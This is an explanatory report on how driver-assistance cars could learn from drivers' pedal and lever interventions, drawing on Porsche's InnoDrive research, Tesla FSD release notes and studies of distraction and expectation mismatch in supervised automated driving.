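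More than half of the presses lasted less than five seconds, too short to be very informative on their own. Schwager therefore added the seconds before and after each press and tried windows of different lengths. Ten seconds on either side worked best for two of the three models, and 7.5 seconds worked best for the third. All three did worse without the added seconds. A model that needs ten seconds of driving after the press can't be used to guide the car's response during the press, but the delay doesn't matter if the aim is to change what the car does on a later trip.

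The three models were existing methods for classifying recordings with several signals. InceptionTime is a deep neural network that detects patterns of different lengths. LSTM-FCN combines a similar network with one designed to retain information from earlier in a sequence. ROCKET, which is simpler, passes the signals through thousands of fixed random filters and summarizes each filter's output in a few numbers, such as the highest value. Training adjusts only the linear classifier that uses these numbers. Random filters can help when a dataset is too small to train good ones.

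Schwager split the presses into five parts, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every press had served as a test once. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of real cases it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The models classified presses in three tasks. The hardest used all 29 classes. The easiest only separated relevant presses, meaning those useful for adjusting the car's speed, from the rest. The third kept the relevant classes separate and merged all the others into one.

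| Model | Relevant or not | Relevant classes kept apart | All 29 classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROCKET | 92.1% | 86.6% | 77.7% |
| InceptionTime | 91.6% | 85.1% | 75.2% |
| LSTM-FCN | 89.8% | 82.2% | 71.0% |

On the easiest task, a rule that labels every accelerator press relevant and every brake press irrelevant scores 75.1%. The 92.1% is a clear improvement on that, though less impressive than it first looks. The models did best on this task after training on all 29 classes, which suggests that detailed labels are worth collecting even if the manufacturer needs only a yes-or-no answer.

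These scores may overstate how well the software would work for new drivers. The thesis describes test parts with the same mix of classes, but doesn't mention keeping each driver's presses in a single part. If Schwager distributed the presses without regard to who made them, the same person's presses at the same roundabout could have appeared in both training and test. Schwager acknowledges that the software still has to be shown to work beyond these 17 people.

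### Which reasons the software could recognise

ROCKET's results for individual classes range from nearly perfect to nothing:

| Actual reason for the press | Presses | Recognised | Most common mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster through a roundabout | 398 | 97% | None above 1% |
| Red traffic light | 195 | 92% | Vehicle ahead missed, or other traffic (3% each) |
| Accelerating before a higher limit | 266 | 90% | Faster on a straight road (8%) |
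| Braking later for a lower limit | 285 | 90% | Faster on a straight road (8%) |
| Faster on a straight road | 426 | 83% | Braking later for a lower limit (7%) |
| Wrong vehicle followed | 133 | 71% | Faster on a straight road (7%) |
| False lower limit or give-way sign in the map | 63 | 67% | Braking later for a lower limit (14%) |
| Slower through a turn | 70 | 51% | Giving way at the turn (34%) |
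| Vehicle ahead missed | 98 | 47% | Red traffic light (23%) |
| Overtaking | 78 | 45% | Faster on a straight road (18%) |
| Hurrying through a green light | 14 | 0% | Wrong vehicle followed (29%) |

The software was best at identifying why a driver pressed the accelerator when the location explained it. Schwager tested which signals mattered by replacing one at a time with random values. Randomizing the distance to the nearest roundabout lowered the score for all 29 classes by 26 percentage points, and randomizing the distance to the nearest turn lowered it by 21. Randomizing the accelerator's position lowered it by only 1.4 points, so where a driver pressed the pedal was far more informative than how hard.

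Location does not distinguish a driver who brakes at a turn because a car is coming from one who brakes there because they like to take turns slowly. The signals included information about the vehicle ahead but not about crossing or oncoming traffic. Schwager proposes adding information about that traffic from the car's cameras and radar, along with the colour of the traffic light. Classification also worked better for larger classes than for small ones (ρ = 0.79), so more recordings of rare situations should help.

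More sensor data would help less with missed vehicles. If the sensors did not detect the car ahead, it is missing from the data, and the driver appears to brake for no reason. This may be why the software so often mistook these cases for braking at red lights, since the colour of the lights was also missing from the data.

The result for the false 50 is worse than anything in the table, because the software has no class for it. Schwager combined accelerating past a wrong speed limit with accelerating on a straight road because the driver preferred to go faster, since the two couldn't be told apart from the recorded signals, only from the driver's voice note. Schwager treated one kind of wrong limit separately. If the map contains a lower limit that doesn't exist, InnoDrive starts to brake, the driver presses the accelerator, and the camera never finds a sign, which identifies the map as the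 source of the error. The false 50 doesn't fit this pattern, because the camera does find a sign at the junction.

Both limits are among the 20 signals, so the software could use a difference between them as a clue, but a driver hurrying through roadworks would produce the same pattern.

Of the 189 corrections of speed limits and give-way signs in the commuting data, Schwager merged 91 with preferences and excluded another 51 because the drivers had changed the set speed. That left 47, or a quarter, in a separate class. This hardly matters for Schwager's aim of giving each driver a better speed at each place, because the desired speed is the same whether the limit was wrong or the driver disliked it. But someone who wants to repair the sign recognition needs to know which of the two led to the correction.

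The 92.1% score doesn't measure this ability either. The task counts wrong speed limits and preferences as relevant, and wrongly detected vehicles and red lights as irrelevant, so a model could score 100% without distinguishing misclassifications from other reasons for stepping in.

### Why half the flags can be false

Suppose a manufacturer builds a classifier for exactly this purpose, and that it flags every intervention it takes for a correction of wrong input. It catches 80% of the real ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among 1,000 interventions, with the 12% share from the commuting study, the result is:

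| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected wrong input | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Had another reason | 88 | 792 | 880 |
| Total | 184 | 816 | 1,000 |

Only 96 of the 184 flags are right, or about 52%. An engineer who checked every flagged place would find nothing wrong at nearly half of them. In general, if p is the share of interventions that correct wrong input, s the share of these that the classifier catches, and f the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then

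share of flags that are right = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

False flags matter more than missed cases because the other interventions far outnumber the corrections. Catching all 120 corrections instead of 96 would raise the share of correct flags only to 58%. Wrongly flagging 2% of the other interventions instead of 10% would raise it to about 85%, even if the classifier still missed a fifth of the corrections.

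Three of Schwager's 29 classes consist entirely of wrong input: the missed vehicle, the wrong vehicle and the false entry in the map. By a rough calculation from the rounded percentages Schwager published, ROCKET caught about 63% of the presses in these classes and wrongly flagged about 2% of the rest, so nearly four in five of its flags were right. When real cases are rare, missing some is better than raising many false flags. But these figures treat the wrong limits that Schwager merged with preferences as preferences. If those limits count as missed, ROCKET found at most about half of the wrong input that drivers had corrected with the pedals.

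### The same driver at the same place

A single press may be an accident or a response to something that will be gone tomorrow. If the driver presses at the same place day after day, the cause is probably there to stay. Schwager tested how consistent drivers are by calculating an intervention rate:

intervention rate = passes with an intervention / passes on which one was possible

The analysis covered only interventions that drivers attributed to personal preference, at six kinds of place: straight roads, curves, turns, roundabouts, and increases and decreases in the speed limit. Schwager left out passes made behind a slower vehicle, because a driver stuck behind a lorry can't show whether they would rather go faster. Software then grouped passes that were in the same direction and within 100 metres of each other (1,000 on straight roads), counting speeding up and slowing down separately.

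Drivers as a group were not consistent, speeding up on 66% of passes through roundabouts but on only 16% to 34% at the other kinds of place. Individual drivers were not very consistent across places either. With a threshold of 90%, only four of the 17 had a habit that held for a whole kind of place, and for all four it was going faster through roundabouts.

Schwager found consistency when looking at one driver at one place. The data contained 1,185 of these driver-place pairs with at least three usable passes each. Schwager called a driver consistent at a place if the driver intervened on at least two thirds of passes, and concluded that no change was necessary if the driver intervened on a quarter or fewer.

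| | All places | Roundabouts | Lower speed limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervened consistently | 29.2% | 70.4% | 18.8% |
| Inconsistent | 11.6% | 16.9% | 8.8% |
| Rarely or never intervened | 59.2% | 12.7% | 72.4% |

The consistent places accounted for 84% of the 1,500 preference interventions in this part of the data. For example, one driver sped up early for a higher limit at only one spot on the commute, but did so every time there.

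With only three passes, however, a driver who decided by tossing a coin would intervene on at least two of them half the time, and so would count as consistent at half of these places. Such a driver would be inconsistent at 38% of them, but the real drivers were inconsistent at only 12%, so most of them were not acting at random. Schwager accepted the low thresholds partly because drivers made significantly fewer preference interventions on their first commute than on later ones. The thesis recommends more passes and stricter thresholds when using data from customers' cars.

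Tesla already uses a simpler rule of this kind. According to release notes reproduced by Teslarati, version 15 of FSD can slow down for speed cameras, and if the driver cancels the slowdown twice at the same camera, the car stores the location and no longer slows there. The car responds the same way whether the driver cancels because it detected a camera that isn't there or because they want to speed past a real one.

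Repetition has the same weakness at the junction. It would rule out the tractor, because nobody overtakes one at the same spot every morning. But a driver who likes to do 80 in a real 50 zone will press the accelerator there every day, and so will a driver whose car misreads the sign every day. Running the classifier on more passes doesn't help much either, because if it mistakes a driver's preference for a correction one day, it will probably do so again the next. Two flags in a row would raise the share that are right from 52% to 90% in the example above if the flags were independent.

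Interventions by different drivers are better evidence, because drivers' tastes differ. Schwager notes that if everyone intervenes at one place, the map may be wrong there. The commuting data were too sparse to test this, since 77% of the 1,666 places had only one driver and just 31 had five or more. Only one of those 31, a roundabout, had an intervention rate above 80%. Its five drivers sped up on 94% of their passes, but they were colleagues in one department at Porsche and may all like taking roundabouts fast.

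## How corrections change what the car does next

A driver's correction can have four outcomes. The car may store nothing, so the same error comes back on the next trip. It may store a change that applies only in one place. A map company may correct an entry that many cars share. Or the manufacturer may retrain the recognition software and send a new version to the whole fleet.

| What changes | Who gets the change | Evidence behind it | Delay |
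| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Nobody | None | The error returns on the next pass |
| One car at one place | Usually one driver | A single drive in Porsche's trial; two cancellations for Tesla's speed cameras | Until the next pass |
| A shared map | Every car that uses the map | A checked report, or many drivers intervening at the same place | Up to three months, or 18 in many cars |
| The recognition software | Every car that gets the new version, on every road | Many examples of the same kind of error | Months, sometimes more than a year |

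The commercial version of InnoDrive belongs in the first row. For the prototype, Schwager considered whether to change the car's behaviour for every driver or only one, and whether to change it everywhere or only at one place. The commuting data favoured changes for one driver at one place.

One driver sped up on 91% of passes through roundabouts but rarely on straight roads, and another almost never intervened anywhere. Schwager also offers a significance test as evidence of these differences between drivers. But the test as described compares ten kinds of intervention across the 17 drivers, so it shows that some situations prompt more interventions than others, not that drivers differ.

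### What a new map or a new model can fix

A corrected speed limit in the map helps only once it reaches the car. At the junction where the camera picks up the side road's 50 sign, the map's limit is already right. A useful entry there would record that the sign is visible from the main road but applies to the side road. The software could then ignore the sign even when the camera reads it correctly.

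Version 15 of Tesla's FSD navigates the start and end of a trip using a model trained on the routes that Tesla drivers prefer, according to the release notes reproduced by Teslarati. Tesla plans to extend this to the whole route. The notes don't mention using drivers' corrections to fix wrong speed limits.

Retraining takes longer. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* reports that version 14 of Tesla's FSD software arrived in October 2025 and version 15 about 13 months later, with smaller versions in between. Tesla hasn't said whether cars with its older HW3 computer, which run a reduced version of 14.3, will get version 15.

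Tesla lists better detection of road signs in the release notes but doesn't connect it to drivers' corrections. It credits version 15's safety gains to a new vision encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into features the rest can use. Tesla says it trained the encoder on millions of internet videos. Takeovers may also have contributed to the sign detection, but nothing Tesla has published shows how much.

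Corrections can also influence what engineers work on. The best-documented case is the parking feature, where many takeovers led to a new function without anyone having to work out what was wrong at each car park. Musk promised the feature on 17 June, in a post that LatestLY's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Update* (2026) reproduces, and it reached its first users on 21 November.

Retraining the model can fix far more errors than correcting a map entry. If the model learns to recognise signs that face a side road, it will handle the false 50 and thousands of similar junctions that no driver has reported. But it may also start to reject valid signs near junctions, much as FSD discarded valid 30 signs in Brussels. Engineers therefore have to test a new version on the signs that the old one read correctly, as well as those it misread.

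An individual driver can't easily judge whether such an update has worked. Phil Duan, who helps lead Tesla's self-driving work, said the improvement from version 14 to 15 was hard to notice on a single drive and appeared only over millions of miles. But a driver at the junction can see the next morning whether the car still slows to 50.

### Settings and habits

Personalisation means adapting a car to its driver. In *A Survey of Personalization for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Hasenjäger, Heckmann and Wersing distinguish two forms. In explicit personalisation, the driver chooses a setting, such as the gap that adaptive cruise control keeps to the vehicle ahead. The driver stays in control, but choosing takes attention, and the options have to be few and simple. In implicit personalisation, the software infers preferences from how the person drives. This takes no effort from the driver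 and allows much finer adjustments, but the software may get the preferences wrong, and the driver may not understand why the car behaves as it does.

Under Tesla's speed-camera rule, if the driver cancels two slowdowns for the same camera, the car infers that the driver doesn't want to slow for it. The driver can also delete the saved location from a menu.

Explicit personalisation could also apply to misread objects. In their patent application for the Toyota Research Institute, *Systems and Methods for End-User Modification of Driving Behavior of Autonomous Vehicle*, Michalakis and Mason (2019) propose that the car text or email its owner after a takeover. The owner would then open a report on a route they often drive and either label the object that the car misidentified or set a different speed for part of the route. The software would change how the car drives there.

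Unlike pedal inputs, the owner's answer separates what a sign means from how fast the owner wants to drive. The owner can also mark a takeover while driving and explain it later at home. But this is a proposal, and drivers may soon stop reviewing their takeovers if they have to sort through a list every evening.

Most research on personalisation takes an implicit approach, which assumes that people want the car to drive as they do. Hasenjäger and colleagues found little evidence for this. In one simulator study they cite, drivers under 45 tended to prefer their own style, while those over 65 were less comfortable when the car imitated their style than when it used others. In another, drivers preferred a more cautious style than their own and often believed that it was theirs.

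How someone drives by hand may be a poor guide to how they want the car to drive. Schwager recommends letting drivers correct the system while they are using it, as do Hasenjäger and colleagues. Schwager found only one earlier system that kept adapting this way, a form of adaptive cruise control that researchers had tested with two drivers in a simulator. After two rounds of learning, neither driver intervened.

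### Learning from takeovers

The idea comes from imitation learning, in which software learns a task from human demonstrations. The software learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation.

In behavioural cloning, the simplest method, engineers train the policy to copy recordings of an expert performing the task. Schwager uses lane centring to explain why this can fail. A good driver stays in the lane, so the recordings don't show how to get back into it. If the policy makes a small error and drifts across the line, it has no example to copy, and its next error may be worse.

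A later method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the policy drive and make its own mistakes. The expert then supplies the right action for every situation the policy encountered, and engineers retrain the policy on the larger dataset. The added examples include what to do when the car drifts across the line, but labelling every moment of a drive is tedious and error-prone.

Interactive imitation learning often reduces this work by letting the expert take over only when necessary:

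1. Engineers train a first policy, usually by behavioural cloning.
2. The policy drives while the expert watches and takes over if it does something wrong.
3. Engineers update the policy from the takeovers and repeat the second step until the expert rarely has to act.

Even an expert's takeover is an imperfect demonstration, because people need time to react. In lane centring, a recording of a takeover shows the car leaving the lane and then returning. A policy trained to copy that recording would learn to swerve. One method in Schwager's review cuts out the seconds around the start of the takeover and joins the remaining pieces with a smooth path. Another, Expert Intervention Learning, labels the moments just before the takeover and most of the takeover itself as bad, and trains the policy to avoid them. It treats the rest of the drive as good, on the assumption that the expert would otherwise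 have stepped in.

That last assumption is risky with ordinary drivers. A driver who doesn't intervene may be satisfied, but may also be tolerating a small error, still getting used to the system, or tired of correcting it. The Porsche commuter who eventually gave up intervening would have produced many "good" examples.

Ordinary drivers are also less consistent than experts, who have agreed to demonstrate a task and know what counts as doing it well. A driver may be in a hurry one day and not the next. Schwager noticed while labelling the commutes that some drivers press the pedal much harder than necessary because the car has annoyed them. Drivers may also want to do things the manufacturer doesn't want to copy, such as doing 80 in a 50 zone.

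The Porsche researchers therefore borrowed only part of the method. They corrected for late and exaggerated reactions, but their software learns a speed for each place rather than a general policy.

### From a pedal press to a new speed

*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that combines the car's speed profile, which is its planned speed at each point along the road, with the profile the driver produced by pressing a pedal.

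Suppose the car is slowing for the false 50 km/h limit, and at 60 km/h the driver presses the accelerator and holds it for 80 metres.

**Stretching.** The driver probably wanted to go faster before pressing the pedal, so the algorithm moves the start of the intervention back and leaves its end where it was:

d′_i = d_i − α × (d_n − d_i)

Here d_i is the position of a point in the intervention, d_n is the position of its end, and α is the stretch factor, which the researchers set to 0.5. The first point is 80 metres before the end, so it moves back 40 metres. The algorithm never moves a point more than three seconds of driving, which is 50 metres at 60 km/h. It also stretches less near sharp bends, where it might overwrite braking that the car needs.

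**Removing the jump.** Forty metres earlier, the car was still doing, say, 66 km/h. The stretched intervention starts at 60, so the profile would drop suddenly by 6 km/h. The algorithm adds this difference at the start and reduces it steadily to zero by the end:

v′_i = v_i + Δv × (1 − (d′_i − d′_0) / (d′_n − d′_0))

Δv is the difference of 6 km/h. Halfway through the stretched section the algorithm adds 3 km/h, and at the end it adds nothing.

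**Averaging.** The new speed is halfway between the planned speed and the driver's adjusted speed:

v_mean = (v_planned + v_driver) / 2

The algorithm averages the planned speed and the driven speed wherever they differ, including the stretch after the driver releases the pedal, while the car is returning to its planned speed. Averaging reduces the effect of pressing too hard, but a driver who shows exactly the right speed gets only half of the change on the next drive.

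A Savitzky-Golay filter, which fits short curves to neighbouring points, smooths out the remaining bumps. The result becomes the planned profile for the next drive, and the driver can correct it again.

These choices cannot be strictly derived, because a press on the pedal shows where the driver wanted a change and in which direction, but not what speed they wanted. Schwager applied early versions of the algorithm to a set of typical interventions, judged the resulting curves by eye and adjusted the method until they all looked reasonable.

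The algorithm treats changes to the set speed differently. Drivers seldom overreact with the lever, and a new set speed usually lasts for a whole stretch of road, so the algorithm copies it without averaging. It counts repeated clicks of the lever less than two seconds apart as one change. If the driver makes the change within four seconds of passing a new limit, the algorithm applies it from the start of that limit. In Schwager's example, a driver raises the set speed from 60 to 70 km/h just after a 60 sign, and on the next drive the car drives at 70 km/h from the sign onwards.

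### Forty-three drivers in a simulator

To test the algorithm, the researchers recruited 46 Porsche employees who regularly used driver assistance. Two felt unwell in the simulator and one had technical problems. The other 43 drove a winding 4.5 km country road where the speed limit was mostly 80 or 100 km/h.

After two practice drives, each participant drove three times with the standard function. They could intervene on the first two drives but not the third, after which they filled in a questionnaire. They then did the same with the learning function, which started with what it had learned from their second standard drive and updated itself after each drive. The researchers told participants that the functions adapted to them in some way, but not how the two differed.

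| Average result | Standard function | Learning function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speed profile (out of 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Driving time with any intervention active | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| Driving time with a pedal intervention | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Driving time with a changed set speed | 39.8% | 12.4% |

All five differences are statistically significant. General satisfaction rose for 34 participants, fell for six and stayed the same for three. Forty preferred the learning function's speed profile, and fifteen described its driving as more even, natural or human.

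Part of the fall in set-speed interventions comes from how the researchers measured them. With the standard function, a raised set speed counted as an intervention for as long as it was active. Once the learning function had copied the raised speed, it no longer counted. The trial does show that drivers mostly left the copied speeds alone, although they could have changed them.

The study's design allows other explanations for the higher ratings. Everyone used the standard function first, because the learning function needed their interventions to learn from, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Schwager thinks this effect was small because participants had already made five drives before rating the first system. Porsche employees may also judge a Porsche function differently than customers would. The sessions, planned to last an hour, were too short to show whether interventions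 would eventually stop. With both systems, participants intervened slightly more on the second drive than on the first, and some said they had first wanted to watch what the car did.

The trial only weakly supports the commuting study's suggestion that intervening makes drivers dissatisfied. Participants who intervened less tended to be more satisfied, but the relationship was not significant for general satisfaction (p = 0.096) or for the speed profile (p = 0.060).

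For misclassification, the trial's most important limit is that the simulation had no other traffic and no errors in the map or sign recognition, so no driver ever saw a wrong speed limit. The researchers could therefore treat every intervention as a preference, skip the software that sorts interventions by reason, and test whether a car can learn a driver's preferences. They also left out turns and roundabouts because the simulator could not reproduce them well, although the commuters had been most consistent at roundabouts.

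### What drivers disliked

The most common complaint, from twelve participants, was that the learning function did not show what it was doing. The dashboard might show a limit of 70 and a set speed of 70 while the car drove faster or slower because of an earlier intervention. Eight participants wanted an icon or a short text to explain this. Several preferred the standard function overall, mainly because of this lack of information, even though they liked the learned speeds better.

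Four participants accidentally taught the car a mistake, for example by pushing the lever the wrong way. The car repeated the mistake on the next drive, and the participants found it difficult and irritating to get rid of.

With the averaging rule, an accidental pedal press can take several drives to correct. If one lowers the planned speed from 80 to 60 km/h and the driver accelerates to 80 on each of the next three passes, the planned speed rises to 70, then 75, then 77.5.

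Another five drivers found the learned driving too rough. Their recordings showed that they had intervened abruptly and differently from one drive to the next, and the car had copied some of this. Schwager suggests limiting how much the profile can change at once, or combining several drives before making the first change.

### The false 50 after three mornings

At the junction, the averaging rule would bring the car closer to the right speed each day. The following figures come from a calculation, not from the trial. They assume that the driver presses the accelerator and reaches 80 on every pass, and they ignore the stretching and smoothing.

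| Pass | Target before | Driver's speed | Target for the next pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 km/h | 80 km/h | 65 km/h |
| 2 | 65 km/h | 80 km/h | 72.5 km/h |
| 3 | 72.5 km/h | 80 km/h | 76.25 km/h |

Each pass halves the remaining difference, so after n passes the target is

v_n = 80 − 30 / 2^n

The target speed never quite reaches 80 km/h, but a driver who doesn't mind going 4 km/h too slowly would stop pressing the pedal after the third morning. A driver who instead used the lever to raise the set speed to 80 would have the right speed on the second morning, because the software copies that setting in full.

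The car would still misread the sign, so the dashboard would show 50 every day and other functions would keep using that value. By the second morning, the car would be doing 65 by itself. That is 130% of the false limit, so an ISA system that uses sound would have to warn the driver about a speed the car had set.

Learning the speed would also hide the error, because the junction would no longer stand out in the data once the driver stopped intervening. To find misread signs, a manufacturer would have to keep a record of the original interventions as well as the learned speed.

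The calculation is the same for a driver who does 80 km/h through a village where the limit really is 50. After three passes, the car would drive through at 76.25 km/h without anyone touching the accelerator. In the Porsche trial, the software learned speeds above the limit whenever participants chose them. Schwager notes that a production version would have to comply with the law, but doesn't say how the software would distinguish a driver who is correcting a misread limit from one who is speeding.

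A stored speed can also become wrong later. If the authorities lower the limit at the junction to 50, the car's reading of 50 becomes correct, but the learned target stays at 76.25. The software would need to discard that target when the signs or the map change. At this junction the camera would read the same number as before, so only a map update would reveal the change.

### Keeping bad lessons out

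The complete version of Schwager's system first sorts interventions by reason, then changes the speed only where the driver intervenes consistently. The simulator trial left out both safeguards.

Requiring repeated corrections guards well against accidental ones if the rule is strict enough. Tesla's release notes don't specify whether the two cancellations at a speed camera must be consecutive. Suppose a driver passes a camera 220 times a year and cancels by accident on 1% of passes. The chance of at least two accidental cancellations in the year is about 65%, but the chance of two on consecutive passes is about 2%.

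A driver who habitually speeds will override a correct limit repeatedly, so repeated overrides by one driver don't show that the limit is wrong. Agreement between drivers can help. Suppose that 95% of drivers override a false 50 limit, while only 30% would override a real one. If a manufacturer removes a limit from the map when at least nine drivers in a sample of ten override it, it will remove the false limit 91% of the time and a real one about once in 7,000 cases. But on a wide, straight road where 80% of drivers ignore a real 50 limit, the same rule would remove it 38% of the time. Agreement is therefore better for choosing which places a person should check than for changing limits automatically.

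A third option is to stop the car from learning any speed above the legal limit. UNECE's ban on a stored offset has a similar purpose for Level 2 systems. But the car has to identify the legal limit correctly. If the cap uses the camera's reading of 50, the car can never learn to do 80 at the junction. Using the map's 80 allows that correction, but the car can then also learn to do 80 through roadworks where the real limit is 50.

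The cap could use the map only after the disagreement has lasted through several map updates. By then, most roadworks would have ended and the map should include any permanent new limit, so a camera that still reads 50 would probably be reading the wrong sign. The wait would be most of a year with updates every three months and several years with updates every 18 months, and the driver would have to keep pressing the accelerator until then.

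An undo function limits the damage when the other safeguards fail. Tesla's list of saved cameras is a simple example, but drivers won't look for it in a service menu unless they know the car has saved something. Schwager proposes explaining the learning feature when a customer first turns it on, announcing at the start of a trip that some speeds have changed, and showing an icon where the car departs from its standard profile. A message at the junction, such as "learned speed 76, sign 50", would also remind the driver that the two speeds differ.

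A car with more than one driver needs a separate record for each. Schwager's design stores the learned speeds for the individual driver. Musk said in July 2026 that Teslas would gradually remember each owner's interventions and adapt to them. But 赵 (2026), in *特斯拉FSD更懂车主了！马斯克剧透智驾新进展，正个性化学习车主驾驶偏好*, notes that Tesla had not said whether it would keep several drivers' preferences separate, or whether the learning would happen in the car or on its servers. Without separate records, a borrowed car could drive at 76 km/h past a 50 sign because of another person's corrections.

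## Distraction and the driver's chance of catching an error

A car can learn only from errors that a driver has caught. Catching one takes five steps, and distraction can interrupt any of them. At the junction with the false 50, they look like this:

| Step | At the junction | How distraction gets in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look at the road | See that the 50 sign faces the side road | The driver is looking at a phone |
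| Look at the display | See the 50 on the dashboard | The driver is looking at a different screen |
| Notice the mismatch | Realise that 50 doesn't fit this road | The driver sees both but is thinking about a call |
| Decide | Conclude that the car won't correct itself | The driver leaves it to the car |
| Act | Press the accelerator | The driver has to put something down or move a foot first |

Each of the five steps depends on the one before, so small chances of failure add up. If a driver completes each step they reach nine times out of ten, they will correct 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the errors. If a phone lowers the success rate of the first step alone to five times out of ten, the share of errors corrected falls to 33%.

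A warning helps with the early steps of catching an error by alerting the driver that something needs attention. Misclassifications seldom trigger one, because software that is confident in a wrong reading doesn't detect a problem. The driver may still notice the error from the car's movement, such as when the car slows down after misreading a speed limit as 50. If the car misses a vehicle or displays a limit that is too high, it continues as before, and the driver feels nothing unusual.

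Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) staged a silent error of this sort in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*. Forty-five people drove a simulated city commute five times with a Level 2 system. Until the end of the fifth drive, the system either handled every situation or asked the driver to take over. Then it failed to respond to a 10 km/h sign and a construction barrier 50 metres further on, while the display still showed it as active. A driver travelling at 30 km/h had 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barrier.

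Thirty-four of the 45 drivers stepped in only after they had passed the sign. Twelve of these came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and three of the twelve hit the barrier. Some people would also brake late for such a sign in an ordinary car, and the researchers did not test anyone driving by hand. But the barrier was in plain view, and an attentive driver would have had time to stop.

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, is investigating Teslas that ran red lights with FSD active. The agency will examine whether the drivers had any warning or enough time to respond, according to *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

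### Watching the road and still crashing

An earlier set of experiments shows that drivers can be looking at the road and still crash, so the drivers who hit the barrier may have been looking at it too. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) put 106 Volvo employees in a car with special software that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. The car followed another car around a test track for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. Then the car in front swerved, revealing either a stationary balloon car or a full garbage bag in the lane. The driver had about three seconds to avoid the object, although it had also been visible from a bend 14 seconds before the car reached it.

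The three experiments differed mainly in how the researchers prepared the drivers:

| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation | Crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | A short instruction to supervise the car | None, because the car braked by itself |
| 2 | 16 | A two-page manual, and reminders for drivers who looked away | 5 |
| 3 | 60 | Half an hour of training on what the car couldn't detect, and reminders; half also had to keep their hands on the wheel | 16 |

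Without reminders, drivers' attention lapsed quickly. Eleven of the 30 drivers in the first experiment looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the balloon car appeared. With reminders, nobody in the second experiment looked away for that long.

Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) in the second and third experiments crashed, and Victor and colleagues report that they were looking at the object when they did. Holding the wheel did not help. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

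Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to an expectation mismatch, in which the driver expects the car to deal with a hazard but the car does nothing. In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. In the second experiment, one driver had been about to steer but held back, believing the car would avoid the bag.

At 70 km/h, an object three seconds ahead is 58 metres away. Hard braking at 8 m/s² takes 24 metres, so the driver has to start braking within 1.8 seconds to stop in time. A driver who waits two seconds to see whether the car will brake can no longer stop in time, but may still be able to steer around the object.

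Ten of the 21 drivers said they had not perceived the object until the car in front swerved, although their eyes had been pointing towards it earlier. They may have looked without seeing, which would put the failure at the third step rather than the fourth. Victor and colleagues mention this possibility but think wrong predictions explain the results better.

Looking away still mattered. In the third experiment, about six of the 16 drivers who crashed had glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who avoided the object.

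The 28% is not an estimate for real roads, because the drivers knew they were in a study, there was no other traffic, and some thought hitting the object would be harmless. But their training had explicitly covered obstacles the car couldn't detect, and half an hour of faultless driving was enough for some of them to disregard that training.

Complacency is a related problem that affects the earlier steps. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) cites a 1976 definition of complacency as self-satisfaction that makes people less vigilant, often because they assume without good reason that the system is working. A complacent driver at the junction doesn't look at the sign, so a reminder to watch the road can help. It can't help a driver with an expectation mismatch, who sees the sign and the 50 on the dashboard but waits for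 the car to resolve the discrepancy.

### Where drivers look when the car is driving

Most recent studies find that drivers do more secondary tasks when a Level 2 system is on. In *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) combined four sets of recordings from everyday driving. They found that drivers took up secondary tasks more often, and spent a larger share of their time on them, when the system was active than when it was available but off.

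This doesn't prove that the system caused the distraction, because drivers decide when to turn it on and may choose quiet stretches of motorway, where they would be more likely to pick up a phone anyway. But a month-long study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared assisted and unassisted driving among 29 people who had each borrowed a Volvo. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups in the study ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more with the assistance on. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, and the third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

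Drivers seem to adjust their glances to how demanding the road feels. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) draws on a year of recordings of people using touchscreens in ordinary traffic. They glanced into the car for longer when lane centring was on and more briefly at higher speeds. This is sensible as long as the system reads the road correctly. When the system misreads the road without warning, the road feels no more demanding than before, so the driver has no reason to look up sooner.

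Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios review two studies in which people using adaptive cruise control paid less attention to the road and reacted more slowly to hazards. In another study they review, drivers reacted more slowly in critical situations even though they did no more secondary tasks, such as using a phone. They also interviewed 60 Australian drivers and found that over-reliance and complacency were common, though interviews can't show how often either one delays a reaction.

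Not everyone agrees that driver assistance reduces attention. AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* describes an experiment in which mental workload was higher with Level 2 assistance than without it. The foundation, a US road safety charity, suggests that drivers may pay more attention to their surroundings when they have to supervise a car. But the workload measure doesn't show what drivers were attending to, and a driver puzzling over the dashboard also has a high workload. People are also likely to supervise more conscientiously in an experiment than in their fourth week with a borrowed car.

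### Cameras that watch the driver

Many manufacturers now use a camera to check where the driver is looking. Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on selected motorways, has one on the steering column. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds, the car gives an alert. It then gives further alerts and eventually slows down.

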